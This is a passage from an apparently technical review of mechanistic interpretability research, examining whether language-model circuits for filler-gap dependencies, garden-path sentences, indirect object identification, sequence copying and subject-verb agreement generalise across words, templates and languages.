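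The one-clause directions scored above chance at "who", "the" and "nurse". Their scores fell at "said", then rose through the second clause and were clearly above chance again at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues conclude that there is little meaningful transfer from main to embedded clauses, and that the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

That conclusion seems stronger than the results support. The success on the first three words is little evidence about clause boundaries, since the model has not yet reached one and its activations are the same as in a one-clause sentence. The failure at "said" is also hard to interpret. The test pairs "said" with "liked" because both are the first verb after the filler, but the gap is expected right after "liked", whereas after "said" the model still has to keep track of the filler. Training also included no verbs like "said" that introduce another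 clause. The fairest comparison is between the one-clause verb and the second verb, and there the direction did transfer to some extent.

The model may therefore encode a filler differently depending on whether its gap is expected now or later. Training a single direction on both lengths and testing it on three-clause sentences would show whether any part of the encoding stays the same across lengths.

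Directions trained on two-clause sentences did much better. They transferred to two-clause versions of constructions left out of their training, scoring above both controls at nearly every position. So the model shares a representation of distant fillers across constructions, but it is still in doubt whether the mechanism found in short sentences extends to long ones. For agreement, copying activations between sentences with and without a relative clause mostly worked well, but that test swapped a whole circuit rather than a single trained direction.

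### Models trained on little text

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than any person encounters. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the DAS experiment on a small 12-layer model trained on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children. The table gives the average best scores after one pass through the training corpus.

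| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer between constructions was weaker than transfer within them but still substantial. The transfer scores were near 1 after a million tokens of training, around 3 after 10 million, and above 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to fillers at around 18 months, long before they have encountered that much language.

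Desai and Nair had predicted better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, in line with results from the larger models, but found the reverse. It isn't clear whether this difference lasts, because they write in the text that the two directions became similar with further training, but in a figure caption that the difference persisted and slightly increased.

Matching animacy helped here too, by 0.67 points on average. So a model doesn't need billions of parameters or web-scale data to develop a partly shared mechanism that is sensitive to the items involved. But the gap is followed by a question mark in one construction and a full stop in the other. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could affect their results, and it may account for some of the loss in transfer between constructions.

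### Word detectors and syntactic features

DAS can show that a model registers a filler, but not which cues it uses. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) looked for such cues in garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. These sentences have no filler at the front, but they pose a similar problem, since the model has to work out whether a noun is the verb's object.

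Hanna and Mueller used the sparse-autoencoder method of Marks and colleagues to find features that affected the choice between the two continuations. They found 65 features in Pythia-70M for sentences like this one and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can continue with a full stop or "was". They labelled each feature by hand, using the texts that activated it most.

Most of the features were word detectors in the token vectors or the first two layers. One activated only on "the" and still affected the prediction, although "the" favours neither reading. Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. The model therefore used both grammatical information and cues that look irrelevant. A detector for "the" isn't necessarily a shortcut, though, because a model has to identify words before it can parse the sentence.

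To check that the grammatical features mattered, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off in sentences like the one about the politician, and adjusted the features for clause endings to match. The model's preference moved from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

These features are only part of the mechanism. Faithfulness was 0.20 for the guitarist type and 3.48 for the politician type. The second score means the circuit's preference is far stronger than the whole model's, so the missing parts must on balance reduce that preference. Reaching a faithfulness of 1 would take many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand, and some of those could also be word detectors.

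Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, used the same features to continue garden-path sentences and to answer yes-or-no questions about completed ones. It answered 83% of the questions correctly for the guitarist type and 71% for the politician type. But the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those behind its choice of continuation (0% and 0.2%), and changing the continuation features barely affected the answers. Many of the features that mattered most for the questions simply promoted "Yes" or "No". A circuit found using next-word prediction may therefore contribute little when the model answers questions about the same kind of sentence.

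## New names and new templates in the indirect object circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Unlike verb agreement, the task doesn't require stored facts about particular words, because the model can find the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Its circuit should therefore be among the most likely to work equally well for all words of a class.

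### How the circuit picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads and works in three steps:

1. Detect the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads reach the same result indirectly. An earlier head records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it, and the induction heads then attend to that word.
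2. Suppress attention to the repeated name. At "to", where the model predicts the next word, four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John". Their output steers later heads away from "John".
3. Copy the other name. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and make the name they attend to more probable.

Wang and colleagues measured the same gap as in the agreement tests, but between the two names instead of the two verb forms. The average gap was 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the other in 99.3% of sentences. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the gap remained. For this ablation they used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. These averages keep the template's grammar but not the information about which name is repeated.

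The circuit also has eight backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. So in any transfer test, such as one with new names, a small change after ablating the name movers wouldn't show that these heads do nothing there.

### Which steps can ignore the name

Detecting a repeated name only requires matching two identical tokens, so it shouldn't matter which name is repeated. The duplicate token heads attend to a token's earlier occurrence even in strings of random tokens. They mainly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the detecting heads with output from sentences that repeated a different name in the same places. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position of the repeated name had at least 88% of that effect.

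Suppression depends more on the name. The table shows the gap after Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from a different sentence. "Position" means whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause.

| Repeated name in the other sentence | Same position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| The same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
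| The name that should be the answer | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

gap ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position matches and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the name that should be the answer. So the heads mostly signal which position to avoid and, to a lesser extent, which name to avoid. The name signal varies with the name, but that doesn't make it lexical memorisation, because it could work the same way for every name, as the number signal does for every noun in an agreement circuit.

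The copying step has to use the name, so it can be general only if it treats all names alike. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the activations at a name and calculated what a name mover would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence of general copying, though a head could score this high and still never copy a few of the names.

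The calculation starts from activations taken after the first MLP block, so it doesn't test whatever that block does with names. Ablating the block reversed the model's preference, making "John" more probable than "Mary". Wang and colleagues left MLP blocks out of the circuit but kept them working when they tested it. As with agreement in Pythia-1B, the evidence for a general circuit covers what happens after the first block.

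### Held-out names

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and a list of 20 common words for places and objects, all single tokens. They used the same lists to find and test the circuit, and describe no separate set of names for testing. A random test sentence will therefore often contain a new pair of names, but both names will come from the original list.

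*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), added the missing test on new words. It is a set of shared tasks for comparing search methods. Researchers find a circuit on public data and submit it for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect object task, the private set uses names and direct objects that don't occur in the public training or test data. A circuit fitted to particular names, as the trained map was in the experiment by Sutter and colleagues, should therefore score worse on the private set.

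The benchmark's main results compare search methods with one another rather than public scores with private ones, so they don't show whether a circuit's score drops when the names are new, or by how much.

The model's own accuracy also depends on how one scores it. The 99.3% figure comes from counting an answer as right if the correct name is more probable than the other name. When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small write the next word, it was right 92% of the time on the public test set. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own prompts. A private score would be easier to interpret alongside the model's own accuracy on the private names.

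### Failures that the average hides

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences on which the circuit does worst. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from one other sentence, then compared the circuit's predictions with the whole model's across the entire vocabulary:

divergence = sum over words of [p(word, model) × log(p(word, model) / p(word, circuit))]

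The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.7%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a million pairs of sentences in which the replacement sentence had the same place and object as the original, and another million in which it could have any place and object.

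| Replacement sentence | Average | Median | Exceeded by the worst 1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The figures in the lower row exaggerate the circuit's failure at this task. A replacement sentence about a different object can change the probability of words that have nothing to do with choosing between the two names. In eight of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them", and in the other two it was the right name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing by arguing that, according to the published explanation, the circuit shouldn't depend on places or objects. That is a fair objection to a claim that the circuit is complete, but a weaker objection to the claim that it picks the right name.

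The failures with matched places and objects are harder to explain. In all ten of the worst pairs, the circuit predicted the repeated name, while the whole model predicted the correct one. In one pair, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and "Steven gave a kiss to" should be followed by "Alicia". Nothing about the sentence is unusual, but the circuit made "Steven" at least 240 times as probable as "Alicia". Such cases are too rare to have much effect on an average of 0.59.

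Particular words may explain some of these failures. The dataset has only eight objects, and eight of the ten worst matched pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the results of the looser pairing by object, the worst cases were especially bad for "kiss" and "necklace". They suggest that romantic objects may activate otherwise inactive parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. But they found no such parts, and some results were also bad for other objects. "Basketball" appears in two of the ten worst matched pairs and in four of the ten worst unmatched ones.

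Names may matter too. "Rachel" is the repeated name in four of the ten worst matched pairs, but the published breakdown covers only objects and places. The replacement sentence may also contribute, because it happened to contain the repeated name in three of the ten pairs. To separate these causes, a researcher could change only the object and keep the names, place and replacement sentence fixed. If the divergence rose sharply for "kiss" across many pairs of names, that would be a good reason to look for the missing heads or MLP blocks.

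### Sentences that repeat both names

The circuit's three steps shouldn't work if both names are repeated, because removing every repeated name leaves no answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. A further variant then adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. If the circuit suppressed whichever name occurred most often, it would answer "John" in this variant.

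Wang and colleagues had tested only the whole model on similar sentences, and it gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. Nainani and colleagues tested both the whole model and the circuit, with 200 prompts of each type. The last column of the table shows the results for a larger circuit that they found afterwards.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Gap, whole model | Gap, original circuit | Gap, larger circuit |
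|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the whole model on both variants. With three mentions of "Mary", its gap was 2.6 times the model's. This comes from the way the circuit was tested, so it isn't good evidence of generalisation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John". The test ablates every connection outside the circuit, including those from the second "Mary". The heads then cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit suppresses "John" and gives the right answer.

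Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. It doesn't happen in the intact model, where one S-inhibition head, L8 H6, divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the ablated version, L8 H6 attends mostly to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads attend more to "John" even in the intact model, which may be why that model still gets most of these sentences right.

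Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new sentences to find out what the intact model does. They found the same 26 heads. The circuit for two mentions of "Mary" has ten extra connections, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the detecting heads and the heads that feed them. The circuit for three mentions has 20 extra connections. The original circuit's 110 connections make up 92% of the two-mention circuit and 85% of the three-mention circuit.

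The extra connections make the circuit worse at the task but more like the model. The larger circuits reproduce a little under four fifths of the model's gap, so they are still incomplete. Even so, finding the same heads again is much better evidence of transfer than the original circuit's high score. This evidence applies only to sentence structure, though, because these tests didn't hold out any names.

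The model and the larger circuit also do better on these sentences when "Mary" comes before "John" in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues traced this to head L2 H2, which attends much more strongly to whichever name came first. So a head can belong to the circuit in every sentence but behave differently depending on the template.

### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

A search that averages over many prompts can't reveal such differences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using only prompts that the model got right. Their method starts from the heads that directly favour the right name and asks why each head attended where it did. Before normalisation, a head's attention from one position to another depends on the score

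score = σ₁(x·u₁)(y·v₁) + σ₂(x·u₂)(y·v₂) + …

For a name mover, x is the residual stream at "to" and y is the stream at "Mary". Each u and v form a pair of directions fixed by the head's weights, and σ is the strength of that pair. Because the stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, the score splits into contributions, each from one component along one direction, which Franco and colleagues call signals. They remove the most important signals one at a time until the head no longer attends strongly to "Mary". They add the removed signals to the circuit, then move on to any heads that produced them.

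They compared the circuits of two prompts by the signals they share:

distance = 1 − (signals in both circuits) / (signals in either circuit)

Grouping prompts by this distance gave different results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families according to the order of the names, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller families that matched differences in wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then".

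The two families in GPT-2 small share many signals, but the name mover L9 H9 receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9 H9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the signals seem to reflect more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from texts that strongly activate each signal, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, not conclusive.

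They found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, which used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and how distantly the languages are related was 0.88, based on only six pairs of languages.

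Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) concluded in another version of the work, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, that there is no single circuit for this task in GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma 2.

### Same heads, different signals

This conclusion seems to contradict the finding that all 26 heads carry over to new sentences because the two studies count different things. Nainani and colleagues count heads and the connections between them, and they treat a connection as the same whatever information travels along it. Franco and colleagues also distinguish connections by the direction in which the information is written.

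Suppose two prompts use the same heads and the same ten connections, and each connection carries one signal. Six connections use the same direction in both prompts, and the other four use different ones. The circuits are identical if we compare heads or connections. If we compare signals, they share 6 out of 14, so the distance is 1 − 6/14, or 57%. A researcher could correctly report either that the circuit generalises or that each prompt has its own circuit, depending on which of these they compare.

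Different signals can still come from the same mechanism. In GPT-2 small, L9 H9 has to attend to the first name in one family and the second name in the other, so it needs a different signal in each. The experiment with the S-inhibition heads fits this, because taking their output from a sentence with the opposite name order made the model prefer the wrong name. The two families could therefore partly reflect one mechanism that sends "first" or "second" as needed. But the traces suggest that different heads detect the right name in each family, and if so, the mechanisms differ in more than the signal they send.

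This explanation doesn't work for Pythia-160M. Changing "While" to "Then" doesn't affect which name is correct or its position, so the task doesn't require different signals. That makes the Pythia result better evidence for mechanisms that depend on the template. However, the distance gives every signal equal weight, however much it affects the answer. A researcher could test whether the differences matter by swapping the signals between two wordings with the same name order, much as Yao and colleagues copied activations between sentence structures. If L9 H9's counterpart in Pythia still attended to the correct name, the differences would matter little.

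How much the distinction matters also depends on how the circuit will be used. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour can reasonably expect the same heads to matter in other templates, though the backup heads complicate this. But monitoring the model by reading one signal requires checking that signal in each template and language.

These families all reflect word order, wording or language, and none of the comparisons shows whether the signals also change with the names. To test that, a researcher could trace many prompts with the same template but different names, including names absent from the original list of 100. If the signals differed no more between prompts with different names than between prompts that share a name, they would be as independent of names as the three-step explanation implies.

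## Whether searching with other words finds the same circuit

In most of the tests so far, researchers find a circuit on one set of sentences and try it on others. They can also repeat the whole search with different words and compare the resulting circuits. If common nouns and rare nouns led to the same heads and connections, the circuit would be unlikely to depend on either list. Two searches rarely give the same circuit even with the same words, so it is hard to decide which differences matter.

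### Overlap and transfer

The usual measure of structural overlap is the Jaccard index. For circuits made of edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input, it is

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 60 edges, they contain 140 different edges in total, so J is 60/140, or 0.43. The distance between name-copying circuits in the previous section was 1 − J, calculated from signals instead of edges.

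Researchers measure functional transfer separately by running the circuit found with one set of words on prompts that use the other set and checking how much accuracy it loses.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model sends a noun's number to the verb by two routes, and either is enough on its own. A search that removes everything it can will remove one of them, and small differences between the sentences may decide which. Two searches could then find circuits that share no edges for this step, although each circuit works perfectly on the other's words. Circuits with identical edges may also work differently, because the same heads can pass different signals to each other when the wording changes, as the prompt families for indirect objects showed.

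### A copying task with rare and common words

Makou and colleagues made this comparison in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task was literal sequence copying. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next. The words are random, so grammar and meaning don't help.

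Transformers use induction heads to continue repeated sequences. These heads also help detect the repeated name in the indirect object circuit. For example, a prompt might contain "lamp river" and later "lamp" again. At "river", a previous-token head records that the word before it was "lamp". At the second "lamp", an induction head uses this record to attend to "river" and makes it more probable as the next word.

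Neither step requires stored facts about lamps or rivers. Sequence copying, like the indirect object task, should therefore be a favourable case for finding a general circuit. Word frequency still affected the smallest model, whose accuracy rose from 30% on the rarest words in the main comparison to 67% on the most common. The four larger models scored at least 92.9% throughout.

Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the text used to train Pythia, then sorted the tokens into frequency bands. The main comparison uses four bands, each with 703 lowercase, single-token words and the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth set of prompts, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of the five models.

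No word belongs to two bands, so searches in different bands share no words. Repeated searches within a band draw on the same 703 words. These repeats show how much circuits differ when the word list stays the same, a baseline that a single search per list would not provide.

### How ACDC prunes a model

The search method was ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which starts from the whole model and removes edges one at a time:

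1. Make a corrupted copy of each prompt by replacing the repeated five words with random words from the same band, so that there is nothing to copy.
2. Choose an edge and replace the activation it carries with the one it carries on the corrupted prompt. This is called resample ablation.
3. Compare the resulting next-word predictions with those of the intact model, using the same divergence that measured the worst cases of the name circuit.
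4. If the replacement changes the output by less than a fixed threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Repeat with the next edge, leaving all earlier removals in place. The edges that survive are the circuit.

The last step makes the result depend on which edges have already been removed. If two edges do the same job, removing the first has almost no effect, but the second then becomes essential.

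ACDC kept about 9% of Pythia-1B's 10,009 edges. Makou and colleagues chose one threshold per model using only the control prompts, so differences between bands can't come from different thresholds. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When they ablated only the circuit, accuracy fell to within half a percentage point of zero.

### Edges that differ without specialising

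The table shows the average overlap between circuits from repeated searches in one band and between circuits from different bands.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Most of the variation between circuits found with different words also appears when the search is repeated with the same words. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits from a search with rare words and a search with common words have an overlap of about 0.37, while two searches with the same word list give only 0.385. The low overlap is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Changing the words does reduce the overlap, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model.

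Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining difference matters by looking at band-specific edges, which appeared in only one of the five conditions. If the edges found only with rare words belonged to a mechanism for rare words, they should improve accuracy mainly on rare words. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

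| Model | Gain on the same condition | Average gain on the other four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

The edges that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much with words from other bands, while adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points. The seemingly specific edges were also unstable, since only 1–2% of them turned up in all three searches of their own band. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. Their procedure does detect separate mechanisms in small networks trained to have them, so an insensitive test alone doesn't explain the result.

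A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the original band remains, and it is statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappeared when they set removed edges to zero instead. That is convincing for Pythia-160M, where the added edges then gained 12.7 points on both the original band and the others. In the three largest models, though, zero ablation was so damaging that the edges gained less than half a point on any band, too little to compare. With averages instead of zeros, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points but varied too much to be significant. A slight dependence on the words is therefore still possible. The main test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

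### The shared core

The edges found in all five conditions give only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When Makou and colleagues included edges found in at least three conditions, the shared core recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant routes would explain this, because requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions excludes it if one search happens to discard it, even if the other four keep it.

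The heads known to copy are mostly in the strict core. It contains every head labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven of eight in Pythia-410M. Previous-token heads are also overrepresented there. Band-specific edges more often involve heads that attend to the start of the prompt or spread their attention widely. The search therefore finds the central mechanism whichever words are used, and its results differ mostly in the supporting parts.

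Circuits found with common words still do worse on rare words than circuits found with rare words do on common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The gap was 5 to 9 points in the other models above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues explain that circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A compact circuit found with familiar words may therefore leave out connections the model uses for rarer words, even if the model has no separate mechanism for them.

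Word frequency also affects how early the model's prediction settles. Makou and colleagues read off the prediction each layer's activations would give if the model stopped there. The prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% of the way for rare ones. They found no clear cause, although late MLP blocks contribute slightly more for rare words.

They also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it seems, because they report the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By then the stream already determines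 the next word, so the swap would succeed even if different circuits had produced the two answers.

### Agreement with nouns of different frequency

Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, using six-token prompts in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Another noun, the attractor, always stands between the subject and the verb, and both nouns come from the same frequency band.

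They could match word length for only three frequency bands (low, medium and high), so the main results come from those. A band of very common words and a control served as secondary checks, again giving 75 circuits in total. On average, the circuits kept 89.5–93.8% of the model's accuracy. Ablating them reduced accuracy to below 1%. Guessing would get half the verbs right, so the ablated models must have consistently preferred the verb that fits the attractor.

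| Model | Average edges in circuit | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Advantage on own band (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.1 |

The last column compares a circuit's accuracy on its own band with its accuracy on the other two. Only Pythia-410M's 1.9-point advantage remained significant after a correction for testing five models. It persisted when Makou and colleagues excluded some mislabelled nouns. It shrank to 0.2 points with zero ablation, but that method damaged the circuit so badly that they don't count the drop as proof that the advantage was an artefact.

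Edges specific to one band helped other bands 94–99% as much as their own. Between 28 and 367 edges were found in at least three of the five conditions, and on average these came within about 4% of the full circuit's accuracy. Two of the patterns from copying did not recur. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits found with common nouns transferred to rarer ones better than the reverse.

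These results fit well with the tests of the hand-built Pythia-1B circuit. They cover nouns chosen by frequency instead of by occupation, and they come from an automatic search with no hand-picked neurons. But every subject was a single token and there were only two verb forms, so the results provide no evidence about other verbs or about nouns split into several tokens.

Like other component circuits, these could still store information separately for particular words. An edge from an MLP block carries the block's entire output, so ACDC would keep the same edge even if different neurons in the block stored grammatical number for common and rare nouns. Makou and colleagues say that they did not test whether features inside a component specialise. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, so if two bands used the same edge at different words, their circuits would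 not show the difference.

### Edges or whole components

A circuit's score depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Suppose the circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not A's edges to 20 other components. In edge-level evaluation, only B receives A's normal output, and the other 20 receive A's output from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, all 21 receive the normal output because A belongs to the circuit.

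Makou and colleagues scored the strict shared core for sequence copying at both edge level and source level. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. Pythia-70M had the smallest difference, 22 points. A core that lacks most of the connections it needs can therefore look nearly complete under source-level evaluation.

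The extra connections matter for transfer because they could be the ones that handle the new words. If a circuit found with common nouns lacks an edge that rare nouns need, source-level evaluation may restore the edge without the researcher noticing. The swaps in the hand-built Pythia-1B circuit have the same weakness because they changed the whole output of L13 H7.

Makou and colleagues sensibly recommend edge-level scores as the main measure and source-level scores as an upper bound, but edge-level scores can also be misleading. The name circuit did better than the whole model on sentences that repeat both names only because the test ablated the connections outside the circuit. A circuit's score should therefore be close to the whole model's, not just high.

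### Recurrence across examples and tasks

Li and Subramani compared circuits from single examples instead of whole word lists. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates every unit's effect at once from rates of change, like the relevance patching that ranked the neurons in Pythia-1B, but averages those rates over several points between the normal and corrupted prompts. They kept the top 10% of units for each example and counted a unit as recurring if it appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

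Heads and MLP blocks recur far more than neurons, as the first section reported, but their circuits are much less specific to the task:

| Units in the circuit | Median share that recurs across examples | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Finding the same component circuit with different words is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task, because circuits for different tasks also share many components. Pairs of circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If agreement circuits for two lists of nouns overlapped by that much, they would be no more similar than the circuits for, say, addition and name copying. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were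 MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token.

The search method affects which circuit is found at least as much as the task does. When Li and Subramani compared the component circuits that relevance patching and EAP-IG found for the same task, the average index was only 0.23. Comparing one group's circuit found with common words to another group's circuit found with rare words would therefore be uninformative unless both groups used the same method.

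The examples differed in much more than one word, and Li and Subramani did not compare examples that share words with examples that don't, so the low figure for neurons doesn't show that each word has its own neurons. The figure could also be low because the estimates are noisy, or because the method ranks redundant neurons differently each time, as seems to happen with edges in Pythia.

Ablating the few recurring neurons reduced the models' accuracy on new examples by about half, after subtracting the effect of ablating random neurons. Name copying was the exception, with no loss. This would make sense if the models copy names mainly through attention heads, because these circuits contained only MLP neurons.

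Sparse-autoencoder features don't seem to avoid this trade-off. Li and Subramani tested them in one model, Gemma 2 2B, where feature circuits recurred only slightly more than neuron circuits and were about as specific to their task. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

A claim that a circuit transfers to new words would be more convincing if it were based on neurons or features. For agreement, a researcher could find the neurons that recur across sentences with one list of nouns, ablate them in sentences with another list, and check that this impairs agreement much more than it impairs name copying or addition.

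### Units that respond to grammatical errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, repeated a search on two halves of the same data. They used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each set tests one point of English grammar, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they looked for the units (single entries of the residual stream after a layer) whose activation at the last token differed most in size between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They kept the top 1%, which in Gemma 3 4B is 870 of about 87,000 units.

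They then divided each set into two halves of 500 pairs and ran the search on each half separately. On average across the models, the two searches shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the set. Choosing units at random would give an overlap of 1%. The overlap was also about 1% when they randomly labeled correct sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", so the high figures don't come from a few units that are always very active.

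However, they divided each set by sentence and describe no lexical split, so the same nouns and verbs could occur in both halves. A unit that responds only to errors with certain familiar words would then appear in both halves and raise the overlap. The random labels don't solve this problem, because they remove the grammatical contrast altogether. The result shows that the search is stable across sentences, but not that it would find the same units with new words.

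Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared BLiMP with three other collections of test sentences, which differ in length and construction. The units for agreement and filler-gap sentences overlapped significantly more than chance. This is better evidence, since the other collections weren't generated from BLiMP's templates, but the comparison still doesn't control which words the collections share. One of the collections contains nonsense sentences that others had used to test recurrent networks, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues left those out. Including them would have shown whether the same units respond to implausible combinations of words.

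BLiMP comes close to providing a lexical split because it has separate sets for subjects with regular and irregular plurals. If the same units responded to both, they would be unlikely to depend on the ending "-s". The average overlap across all pairs of subject–verb agreement sets was 40%, but this includes sets with different sentence structures.

Comparing languages changes nearly all the words. In Gemma 3 4B, the units for agreement overlapped by about 10% on average between English and Russian, and by about 2% between English and Chinese. The English–Russian overlap is well above the 1% expected by chance, but far below the overlap between two halves of an English set. The lower overlap between languages could come from the words, the grammar or both. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement.

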